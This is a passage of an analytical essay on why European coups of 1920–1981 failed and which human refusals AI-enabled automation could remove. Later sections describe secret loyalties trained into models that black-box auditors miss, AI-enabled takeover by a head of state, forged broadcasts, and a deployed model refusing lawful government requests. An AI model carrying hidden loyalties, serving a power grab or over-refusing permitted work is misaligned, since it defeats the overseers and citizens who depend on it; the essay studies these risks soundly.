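Plotters with a deadline may accept worse odds because they also stand to lose something by waiting. Lüttwitz was about to lose the Ehrhardt Brigade, Challe wanted to stop the Evian talks, and Tejero acted during the vote on a new prime minister. Their failures are therefore less surprising than they would be if all three had waited for the best moment.

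In Capozza's model, people influence the outcome through arms, command and proximity to power. Numbers alone add nothing, so "a mass mob is not a small coup". Because the model assumes this, it is not evidence that crowds are unimportant. Even under this assumption, crowds can matter indirectly. A colonel whose conscripts will not leave their barracks has lost his command in practice, and Kapp could hardly command distant garrisons when nobody was working the telephone exchanges.

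Capozza also argues that undecided officers have reason to choose a side early, because the winners purge the losers. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, up to the point where officers become afraid to join them. Franco's former minister Serrano Suñer reasoned similarly when he told Salan that the Algiers revolt was lost because the generals had killed nobody. But most of the undecided commanders in Algeria and Spain waited, perhaps because neither side seemed likely to purge them for hesitating.

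### Who refused, and when

Comparing the four countries is less precise than using the datasets, but it shows the order of events, which the datasets leave out. In the table, "stalled" means the plotters had stopped gaining the support they needed.

| Attempt | Who refused | When | Were the plotters already stalled? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Leaders of the parliamentary right | 4–13 March | No | Strong |
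| | Senior officials in Berlin | From 13 March | No | Fairly strong, but some may have been waiting |
| | Many regional commanders | 13–14 March | No | Fairly strong on their conduct, weak on their motives |
| | Strikers | From 13 March, nationwide by 15 March | Partly | Strong on the disruption, disputed on how far it decided the outcome |
| | Army engineers and security police in Berlin | 16–17 March | Yes | Fairly strong |
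| France, 1961 | The commander at Oran and the navy | 22–23 April | No | Strong on their conduct, weaker on their motives |
| | Conscripts in Algeria | Mainly after the broadcast of 23 April | Partly | Strong that refusals took place, weak on numbers |
| | Pilots | By 24–25 April | Partly | Strong on the effect, weak on when they began |
| | Strikers in mainland France | 24 April | Yes | Strong on the strike, weak on any effect in Algiers |
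| Italy, 1964 | Nobody clearly | – | Nobody gave the order to begin | Weak |
| Italy, 1970 | Officers at the Defence Ministry | Night of 7–8 December | No | Weak, mainly Borghese's own explanation |
| Spain, 1981 | The king, his secretary and General Juste | Evening of 23 February | No | Fairly strong, though much of it comes from the palace |
| | Most captains general | Evening of 23 February | No | Moderate, mainly one colleague's note |
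| | Tejero, who rejected Armada's government | After midnight | Yes | Strong |

In Germany, France and Spain, people in high positions refused before large numbers of ordinary people did, so elite defection better explains why the plotters stalled. The Italian evidence is too weak to add much, though Borghese's own account also supports this explanation.

The table gives more support to mass noncooperation as an explanation of why stalled plotters gave up. Kapp and Challe had stalled by the first Sunday of their revolts, but Kapp stayed in Berlin until Wednesday and Challe carried on until Tuesday evening. Meanwhile, strikers cut Kapp off from the rest of Germany, and conscripts and pilots deprived Challe of most of what he had left. In Spain, refusals at the top were enough to stall the coup and end it.

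Spain therefore shows that a coup can fail without mass noncooperation. None of the four countries provides the opposite case, in which the public alone defeated plotters backed by the generals and politicians. Even in Burkina Faso in 2015, which Zunes counts as a success, loyal army units helped arrest the plotters.

### How strikers and conscripts can influence commanders

The order of events cannot settle the question completely, because a commander may refuse to join a coup in expectation of a strike that has not yet begun. Zunes accepts that many French and Argentine units were neutral and might have joined a more promising coup. He argues that civil resistance changed their calculation, because they could see that if they joined they would have to shoot unarmed civilians, arrest well-known people and rely on soldiers and officials who might not obey. On this view the officers made the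 decision, as Singh says, but the public changed what they expected to happen.

Baker and colleagues use a model that makes this argument more exact. The government's strength is the share of potential participants who would have to join the coup to bring it down. Each potential participant has his own slightly inaccurate impression of that strength, and he joins if the government looks weak enough. Let *b* be the gain from joining a successful coup divided by the loss from joining a failed one. When everyone's impression is almost accurate, a coup succeeds if the government's strength is no greater than *b*/(1 + *b*).

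Suppose officers think they would gain three times as much from success as they would lose from failure, so *b* is three. The limit is then three quarters, and they can bring down a government that falls only if 60 per cent of them join the coup. If a general strike persuades them that they would take over a country without trains, electricity or tax revenue, *b* might fall to one. The limit would then drop to one half and the same government would survive, even if the strikers had never spoken to a soldier or changed any officer's political views.

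These invented figures show only that the effect is possible. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given limited support to the predictions of such models. Historians need evidence of what commanders thought at the time to show that the effect occurred in a real coup.

In Germany, there is some evidence that the strike influenced elites, at least the politicians who negotiated with Kapp, who feared it would become a revolution. But the generals' doubts about whether their own men would obey had helped Kapp on the first night, so commanders who expect disobedience may abandon either the government or the coup.

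Evidence from Algeria shows that officers could see their men's hostility, but not how many officers stayed out of the coup because of it. In Spain, by contrast, the captains general worried about the king's wishes, each other's intentions, Milans's competence and the risk of civil war. In their known statements, they hardly mentioned general strikes or disobedient conscripts.

The Italian case suggests that expecting public resistance doesn't always deter plotters. In 1964 President Segni expected mass protests, and de Lorenzo planned to arrest people who could have organised them.

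Zunes goes further and suggests that even where the public did not mobilise, the prospect of resistance may have led some members of the elite to side with the government. This is plausible, but without evidence from those involved, a writer could use it to credit the public with any general's refusal. The elite's influence on the public is easier to document, since the German strike call and de Gaulle's broadcast both came from members of the elite and helped to start the mass noncooperation that others in the elite then had to consider.

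### Successful coups and abandoned plots

All the main cases here are failures, which limits what historians can learn from them about why coups fail. Hesitant generals and uncooperative officials also appear in coups that succeed. To know whether refusal caused these attempts to fail, historians would need to compare them with similar ones that succeeded.

The nearest successes are the soft coups in Bavaria in March 1920 and France in May 1958. The two coups that survived civil resistance in Zunes's study, in Honduras and the Maldives, were similar in that civilians led them and gave the change of government a legal appearance. These four cases suggest that politicians and judges who accept a new government can make mass noncooperation much less effective, because resisters can no longer point to an undisputed lawful authority. But four cases are too few to prove this, and Bavaria and France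 also had leaders whom many citizens wanted.

The large datasets include successful coups, but most of their coups took place in countries very different from these four. On the Polity index, which runs from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic), the average score in the data that Baker and colleagues use was −2.4 for failed coups and −4.0 for successful ones. France scored 5 in 1961. Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, found that overthrowing an elected leader is a different kind of event from overthrowing an autocrat, with different effects on a country's institutions and economic growth. A success rate that combines the two is therefore a poor guide to Armada's chances in Madrid.

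Baker and colleagues also found that richer countries have fewer coup attempts, but that income had no clear effect on whether an attempt succeeded. They could estimate the effect on success only from years with a coup attempt, so they may have missed a real one.

Powell and Thyne's dataset leaves out plots that end early, while the Cline Center's appears to include some. Historians know about Operation Galaxia and the Spanish colonels' plan of 1982 only because someone reported or uncovered them. If mass noncooperation deters coups, its greatest successes may have left even less trace. No dataset would include an officer who considered a coup, decided that his conscripts would never follow him and told nobody.

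## Which of these refusals automation could remove

General de Lorenzo's 1964 plan relied on the Carabinieri alone, but he still needed thousands of them to obey him. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do work that previously required many people to cooperate, so a plotter might need help from hardly anyone.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this argument most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. They think mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This explanation is close to Singh's idea of a coordination game. They fear that automation would end the dependence on soldiers.

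They write about AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and about robots that could fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that such systems were far beyond anything that existed, but plausible within five or ten years.

### Three ways to need fewer people

A commander has to earn his soldiers' allegiance and can lose it, but developers could build AI systems that always obey one person. In one of the report's examples, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first. Even if nobody is planning a coup at that point, the head of state now has soldiers that may carry out an illegal order.

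Davidson and his co-authors also worry about hidden loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the public while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company might have its systems build such a loyalty into later systems, including some that control military equipment.

The last mechanism is exclusive access. A few people might have AI systems much more capable than everyone else's, and use them for political strategy, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons development. This could happen even if the army had automated nothing.

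A plotter would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Forethought adds that AI workers could make strikes ineffective after a coup, and that the new ruler could then replace even his own supporters.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no plotter. It argues that governments and economies have served people fairly well because they depended on people's work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens were represented, and unions would lose leverage once employers could replace their members. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that a country would no longer need empowered and healthy citizens to compete.

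*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares such a state to those that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on public jobs and services, presumably in part because citizens can still revolt even if their work brings in little revenue. A government might therefore keep looking after people it did not need, unless automated soldiers also removed its fear of them.

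*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the scenarios are right, however, citizens could lose their power to resist a coup years before anyone attempted one. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar also stressed gradual change, alongside deliberate power grabs.

### Later work on hidden loyalties and access

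Research since 2025 has made secret loyalties in AI models less speculative. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train such loyalties into models with openly available weights, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can fail to detect them. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Under the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, this worrying behaviour would count as a secret loyalty only if somebody intended it and did not disclose it.

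The same summary distinguishes narrow loyalties, in which a set trigger produces a set action, from broad ones, in which the model determines when and how to help. Even a narrow loyalty could matter in a coup. Kapp benefited on his first morning because government troops did nothing, so a hidden instruction that only kept government units from acting would have served him well.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models like Claude Mythos reduce the number of accomplices needed for "targeted political disruption". The AI company Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws. Such models may have this effect, but the European plotters already had the means to disrupt. Ehrhardt, Challe and Tejero all seized their first targets within hours. They failed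 because they could not get others to join or obey them afterwards.

The post also raises concerns about who gets to use these models. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to let them repair their defences, so one private company decided whom to protect. The post suggests that plotters might try to pressure or infiltrate a company in that position. Its managers and engineers would then be among the people whose cooperation a coup needed, as the Reichsbank's staff were in 1920.

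### The refusals of 1920, 1961 and 1981

The table assumes that machines do the work reliably and obey whoever is authorised to command them. It does not cover whether the plotters would have had that authority, and in several cases they would not have.

| Refusal | Effect of automation | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Generals who would not defend Berlin, 1920 | Removes it, if the minister commands the units directly | The minister |
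| Officials in Berlin, 1920 | Moves it | System administrators, suppliers |
| Strikers, 1920 | Removes much of it | Workers in the jobs that remain |
| Politicians who would not join Kapp, 1920 | Leaves it intact | The same politicians |
| Conscripts in Algeria, 1961 | Removes most of it | Technicians, and anyone able to cancel the units' orders |
| Pilots in Algeria, 1961 | Moves it | Remote operators, ground crews |
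| Loyal troops who would not fire on the rebels, 1961 | Removes it | Their commanders |
| The king, 1981 | Leaves it intact | The king |
| Captains general, 1981 | Leaves it intact, unless one person controls every command | The same generals |
| Tejero, who kept Armada out, 1981 | Removes it | The deputies |

### Algeria without conscripts

Most of the half million French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. If they had replaced the conscripts, nobody would have locked up captains, mislaid orders or painted slogans on barracks roofs, and de Gaulle would have had far fewer soldiers to persuade with his broadcast.

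With automated forces, Challe might still have lost, because automation could also have removed the disobedience that began the revolt. He had retired, and he relied on his reputation to make serving officers follow him. That would not have worked on machines that accepted orders only from the official chain of command. The legionnaires who tipped General Gambiez's car into a ditch were disobeying their commander-in-chief. An automated regiment that obeyed Gambiez would have turned round.

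Challe's prospects would have been better if each colonel had controlled his own regiment's machines, because a colonel who sympathised with the revolt would not have had to worry about whether his men would follow him. Colonels who were waiting for other colonels to move would still have waited. Nobody knows how many held back because they doubted their men, so we can't say how many more would have joined the revolt with automation.

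If the transport planes had been automated, the power to refuse would have passed from the pilots to the people who directed and serviced the aircraft. In 1961 a few dozen crews decided separately to fly to France. If one headquarters had controlled all the planes, a single decision could have sent them all away or kept them all for Challe. Automation would have made the outcome depend on fewer people, but it isn't clear which side would have benefited.

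Automation would have helped the government on the last evening of the revolt, when de Gaulle ordered loyal troops to fire on the rebels and none did. Automated troops would have fired, and the revolt might have ended sooner, but probably with many legionnaires dead and perhaps civilians too. Singh thought that the two sides in a coup avoid battle because they belong to the same army. Machines would weaken that restraint and make a coup more like the battle that Luttwak described.

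### Berlin with an automated ministry

In 1920 the generals refused to defend the government against the Ehrhardt Brigade, partly because they guessed that ordinary soldiers would not fire, and this let the brigade enter Berlin. If Noske, the defence minister, had directly commanded automated units, he would not have needed the generals or had to rely on their guess. He might not have faced a putsch at all, since the brigade marched because its men objected to being disbanded, and he could have switched off an automated brigade.

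Officials would have lost most of their chances to refuse, because an automated ministry would have carried out Kapp's decrees if it accepted him as an authorised user. The modern equivalent of the stamps that Brecht put in his overcoat would be the power to grant and withdraw access, and the people who held it could still have locked Kapp out. The lawful government could perhaps have done so itself from Stuttgart, whereas in reality it was almost as cut off that week as Kapp.

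But there would be far fewer such people than there were officials in Berlin. Plotters could more easily recruit or threaten them beforehand, and losing one would matter more, as Macy and Evtushenko's work on small groups suggests. This danger does not depend on superhuman AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that overreliance on automation and the merging of administrative and military systems can support authoritarian rule in democracies too, even if the AI is not very accurate or advanced.

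Older technology has already removed part of the strikers' power. The strike hurt Kapp most by cutting his communications, but telephone exchanges no longer need operators to connect calls, and a proclamation no longer needs typesetters. Trams, waterworks and power stations are harder to run without people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots would still need to improve a great deal before they could match people at every task.

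Partial automation could make the remaining workers more powerful. If a power station that once needed 300 people needs only ten, those ten can stop it without organising anybody else. But ten people are also easier for soldiers to find and force back to work.

In the earlier example from Baker and colleagues' model, the government survived because the prospect of a strike made joining a successful coup less rewarding for hesitant commanders. If machines kept the trains and power running, that reward might not shrink, in which case the same government would fall.

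That calculation covers only the economic cost of a strike. The politicians who negotiated with Kapp also feared revolution, and a crowd of unemployed people can start one. Only automated police or soldiers could remove that fear.

Automation would have done little to make up for the refusal of the politicians who turned Kapp down on the first Saturday. He wanted well-known people in his cabinet so that others would accept it. AI systems might have run his ministries without ministers, but they could not have given him the approval of Hergt's party.

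### Spain and the eleven commands

The captains general of 1981 hardly mentioned disobedient conscripts in their known statements, so replacing conscripts with machines would have helped few of them. Elícegui, in Zaragoza, already had tanks at hand but held back because he did not want to be the second general to join the coup.

Automation might still have made some of these generals bolder. They were wary of fighting their colleagues, but a general who expected to lose machines rather than men might have been readier to take the risk. He might equally have feared that automated forces could start a war before he could telephone Madrid.

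Their refusal would have disappeared only if the army had replaced the eleven separate commands with a system that obeyed one person. The outcome would then have depended on who that person was. If the system had obeyed the king, he could have ended the coup as soon as he decided to oppose it. But according to Muñoz Bolaños, he at first favoured letting the joint chiefs announce that they were taking power, until his secretary talked him out of it. A system that acted at once on his first order would have left less time for that conversation. If the system had obeyed the acting prime minister, Suárez, it would have been under the control of a man Tejero was holding at gunpoint.

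"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, each controlling a small group of machines, or large operations could require several people's approval. This would preserve something like the division of command that left Milans isolated. It would also leave officers able to refuse to defend an elected government, as Seeckt and his colleagues did in 1920.

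In Spain, automation would most clearly have removed the refusal of one of the plotters, Tejero, who barred Armada from the chamber when he saw Communists on the list of ministers. If Armada had been able to seize Congress with machines under his own control, he could have walked in and spoken to the deputies. But he wanted a government that looked constitutional, so he would still have needed the deputies themselves to vote for him.

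Armada's supporters also had a legal argument. According to the anonymous opinion in Ferrer Salat's papers, the king could promote a new government if the army and the cabinet came into conflict. Automation would not have settled whether this was correct. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade automated forces to support them. A legal opinion that convinced few generals could matter much more if a single system controlled every brigade and accepted it.

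### Forged and blocked broadcasts

De Gaulle's speech in 1961 and the king's message in 1981 worked because soldiers heard them, believed them and knew that others had heard them too. Plotters could attack any of these conditions. Challe might have been able to jam the radio signal with the technology of his day. In Madrid, soldiers occupied the television building and helped delay the king's message, which went out only after one in the morning.

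Today plotters could also fill such a gap with a forged recording. In 1981 Armada did something similar by word of mouth when he told Milans that the king supported the operation. General Juste disproved the claim by telephoning the king's secretary and asking him two questions. If a machine could have imitated the secretary's voice, that call would not have been a reliable check.

A forged broadcast would have been more useful in Spain than in Algeria. Many Spanish officers had heard that the king approved of the coup, and a fake film of him saying so would have seemed to confirm it. A forged speech by de Gaulle telling conscripts to obey Challe would have contradicted what de Gaulle had said at a press conference 11 days before the putsch, and many of the conscripts wanted to go home anyway. Challe would have gained more by keeping de Gaulle's real speech from reaching the troops, because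 without it conscripts would have had no presidential order to cite when they refused.

Forgeries could also weaken genuine broadcasts. A captain might recognise the real king but doubt that his colonel had believed the message, so the broadcast would no longer create common knowledge. In 1981 this doubt would probably have hurt the plotters, since they needed more regions to rise and undecided generals tend to wait. It would help plotters who already controlled enough automated forces, because they would only need everyone else to do nothing.

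### When the other side has machines too

Rival commanders and governments would acquire automated forces as well. Davidson and his co-authors accept that if everyone had access to the most powerful systems, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different groups could keep each other in check. Their strongest scenarios therefore depend on one group being far ahead, or on something that affects many forces at once. For example, ten commanders with separately built systems would still face a coordination game, but if all ten systems had the same hidden loyalty, somebody outside the chain of command would have made a single decision for all of them long before.

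Military automation may also need more people than the argument assumes. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the uncertainty of conflict tends to frustrate ambitious automation, and that armies which adopt AI are likely to need more institutionalised procedures to make it work. The first night of a coup is particularly uncertain, because both sides wear the same uniform and claim to be lawful. If the paper is right, the staff who maintain the systems and supply their information would take over some of the soldiers' power to refuse. They could obstruct a coup as quietly as the soldiers of 1961 who lost their orders, though it is unclear whether enough of them would realise what they were being asked to do.

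Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, replied to *AI-enabled coups* that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, to take power itself. Plotters without human supporters could not easily use people to keep the system in check. This risk might deter a cautious plotter but might not have deterred Kapp or Tejero, who were not cautious.

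The events of 1920 and 1961, when soldiers refused to fire on rebels, give good support to the claim that automation would strengthen lawful governments. But automation would not protect against a head of state who wants to exceed his powers, and Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. None of the four countries provides a clear test of this danger, because the plotters were trying to replace or pressure the country's leaders. Segni comes closest, because he was already president in 1964. If he had commanded an automated force directly, he would not have needed de Lorenzo or the carabinieri.

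## How far forces are automated, and whether machines could refuse

No head of state in late 2026 has a force like that. Armies have automated parts of finding and striking an enemy, but most of that work still needs people, and so does nearly all the work of controlling a city.

### Drones and their crews

Drones fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of these drones depend on a constant link to a human operator. A pilot steers a first-person-view drone through its onboard camera, but hitting a target with one takes three to six people, any of whom could refuse. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensors, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to strike.

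Software already helps these crews to navigate and recognise targets. But CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to attack it entirely by itself. It describes Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come, but later in the same paper claims that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that armies have used autonomous strike drones in a few places, but not widely. Some autonomous strikes have probably taken place, but they are still rare.

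The US defence department told Bloomberg in June 2026 that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department's unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and raises the possibility that future wars will require "completely autonomous systems". The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

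### Why strikes are not enough to hold a capital

The European plotters mainly needed armed people in particular places. Tejero used almost 200 Civil Guards to hold the deputies, and de Lorenzo would have needed carabinieri to go from door to door with a list of names. A drone can destroy a ministry, but that would do little to help plotters who want to govern the country. It can't occupy the building, question the staff or escort a prisoner to a ship.

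Police forces use face recognition and remotely piloted drones to find people with fewer officers, but officers still make the arrests and guard the prisoners. Today De Lorenzo could compile his list with fewer people, but he would need about as many to arrest and guard those on it.

Governments have mostly automated single administrative tasks rather than whole ministries. In October 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help manage classified information (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If such a system eventually controlled who could read a document, it would take over a small part of what officials do, and whoever configured it could shut other people out. It would still be far from able to run a ministry and carry out Kapp's decrees without Brecht and his colleagues.

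Battlefield weapons could help plotters even before anyone automates the police. A small group of soldiers could hold the buildings while drones deterred loyal units from approaching. For now, the drone crews would have to be willing to fire on their own army, which even loyal French troops refused to do in Algeria in 1961. Drones that needed no crews would remove that obstacle.

### One command or several

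On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set its first operations for 1 October 2027, and says that the command needs authorisation from Congress. According to National Law Review, the president could create it under existing law, though some of its budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander.

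It is not yet clear how many weapons this officer would control directly and how many the officer would only buy and develop for others. Most of the purchasing money would stay with the army, navy and air force. But a shared command would make it easier to put many machines under one person's orders.

CSIS criticizes the American services for each building their own software to coordinate weapons and sensors, while drone manufacturers add more systems of their own. It wants a single system, owned by the military, to replace them. The case for this is strong in a war against a foreign army, because a navy weapon could then attack a target found by an army drone. But CSIS does not discuss how separate systems could hinder a coup. Plotters would have to gain control of each one, much as Milans had to win over the eleven Spanish commands one at a time in 1981.

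### Rules written for war

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also sets out guidelines for making failures rarer and less harmful. States have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

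On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department met its September deadline. CSIS thinks the new version should cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as drones and missiles. Such software matters for coups because whoever controls it could control many units at once.

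Whatever the update contains, the directive is the department's own policy, and the president can have it rewritten. It therefore protects better against a rogue colonel than against a president or defence secretary who wants to exceed his powers.

The UN talks concern the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have ratified. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that government experts instead have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United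 States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Such a ban might keep some of the weapons most useful to plotters out of armouries. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 2001, applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, and excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so it probably wouldn't cover a nearly bloodless seizure of parliament.

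### A supplier that refused

During negotiations over a $200 million contract with the US military, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

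Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the label. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled the label unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision against the company, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

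Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on Bloomberg Law's reporting, explains that Lin's case depended on a law about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. The law in the Washington case covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the use of a system, whatever their motives.

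Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can say no, though doing so may be expensive and may stop little. The company warned that it could lose billions in business. Meanwhile, The Week reports, the armed forces went on using Claude in their bombing campaign against Iran. This shows that an army can keep using software it already has during a dispute over future terms. It doesn't show that the military broke Anthropic's limits, which ruled out only two uses.

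The June memorandum would make it harder for a supplier to refuse in a crisis. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum also calls for models from several suppliers, so one company's refusal would matter less.

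The government has a reasonable case. A commander in a war needs to know that his systems will work, and a company that could switch off an army would itself endanger an elected government. The provision would also protect a country against a company head who secretly altered military systems to serve himself. But if a president used the army against Congress, the provision would leave the supplier unable to stop him.

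### Machines that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building refusal into the machine. In *Law-Following AI*, they argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should obey their principals only within the law. An agent would refuse to commit a crime or breach core constitutional rules, whoever gave the order. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would serve their principals loyally without regard for the law. Earlier writers had imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language.

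Such a system would have handled some of the orders in the European coups more easily than others.

| Order | What a law-following system would have had to judge |
|---|---|
| Challe's orders to the army, Algeria, 1961 | Whether a retired general had any authority, which was easy |
| The cabinet's order not to resist the Ehrhardt Brigade, Berlin, 1920 | Very little, since the order was lawful, though it let the putsch into the city |
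| Milans's order to put tanks on the streets of Valencia, 1981 | Whether he was keeping order while the cabinet was captive or helping those who had captured it |
| The sealed anti-insurrection plans that Aleandri described, Italy, 1970 | Whether there was really an insurrection |
| Orders from Kahr's government in Bavaria, 1920 | Whether a parliamentary vote counts when the army has forced out the previous ministers |

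In the Valencia and Italian cases, a law-following machine would have needed to know what was happening in Madrid or Rome as well as what the law said, and it might have got that information from the officer giving the order. The Bavarian case is harder still, because lawyers who agreed on every fact could disagree about what the law required. Law-following machines would therefore be most useful against an open seizure of power by someone with no legal claim to it, and much less useful against a soft coup.

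Designers would also have to decide what the system should do in doubtful cases. Doing nothing amounts to standing aside, which helped Kapp take the ministries and then deprived him of support elsewhere. A machine that always stopped in such cases would help whoever already held the capital.

### Refusing the wrong orders

A system that can refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one. This has already happened on a small scale. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude turning down some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work. The appeals court accepted that commanders could reasonably worry that the model might not perform a lawful task when they needed it.

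Even a very accurate system could have this problem, because coups are so rare. Suppose a military system receives 100,000 orders a year and wrongly refuses one lawful order in a thousand. It would refuse 100 lawful orders a year, and might go decades without receiving an order to take part in a coup. Officers would want a way to override its refusals, and after a few hundred mistakes they would probably use the override without much thought. A plotter with access to the override could then use it too.

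Somebody therefore has to decide which refusals are correct. If the commander decides, the safeguard fails when he is the plotter, and if the company decides, it gains a power over the army that no voter gave it. Judges usually decide what the law means, but they are slow, and a coup may be over in a night. The Anthropic dispute had been in court for about six months when the appeals court ruled, and the two courts had still reached opposite conclusions about closely related decisions.

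Requiring the defence ministry, parliament and a court to each approve the use of automated forces inside the country could keep the decision out of one person's hands. But on 23 February 1981 Tejero held the cabinet and the deputies in the same room. If Spain's forces had been automated and had needed their approval, the forces would have been unable to move or would have depended on decisions made at gunpoint. The plan would need substitutes outside the building, like the junior ministers who met that night, and a rule for when they take over.

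### Who would check the machines

A model's law-following behaviour is useful only if nobody has secretly trained an exception into it. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, but Kwon and colleagues warned that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss them. Auditors would need access to the model's training and internal workings, and would have to repeat the audit after each significant update.

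Current military oversight falls well short of this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six of them had identified risks in using the systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February.

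These figures concern ordinary reliability and oversight, and the survey was small. But a department that doesn't know whether it will monitor a system for ordinary faults is unlikely to notice a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden.

### Whether similar machines act alike

Dividing control among several machines helps prevent a coup only if they can respond differently to the same order. Suppose a plotter needs ten automated units, and each has an even chance of refusing his order. The chance that all ten obey is about one in a thousand if they respond independently, but one in two if they are identical copies that all respond the same way.

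Even ten units of different designs might not decide independently if they could see each other. Suppose they receive the order one after another, and each takes an earlier unit's obedience as a sign that the order is lawful. The first has an even chance of refusing, but if it obeys, the other nine do too, so the chance that all ten obey is again one in two.

A refusal could spread in the same way, if the units took it as a sign that the order was unlawful. The plotter would then get either all ten units or none, depending on whether the first one obeyed.

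These chances are invented, but they show a weakness in dividing control. An army could give each of ten commanders his own automated force so that no one person controlled them all. This would give much less protection if the machines copied each other.
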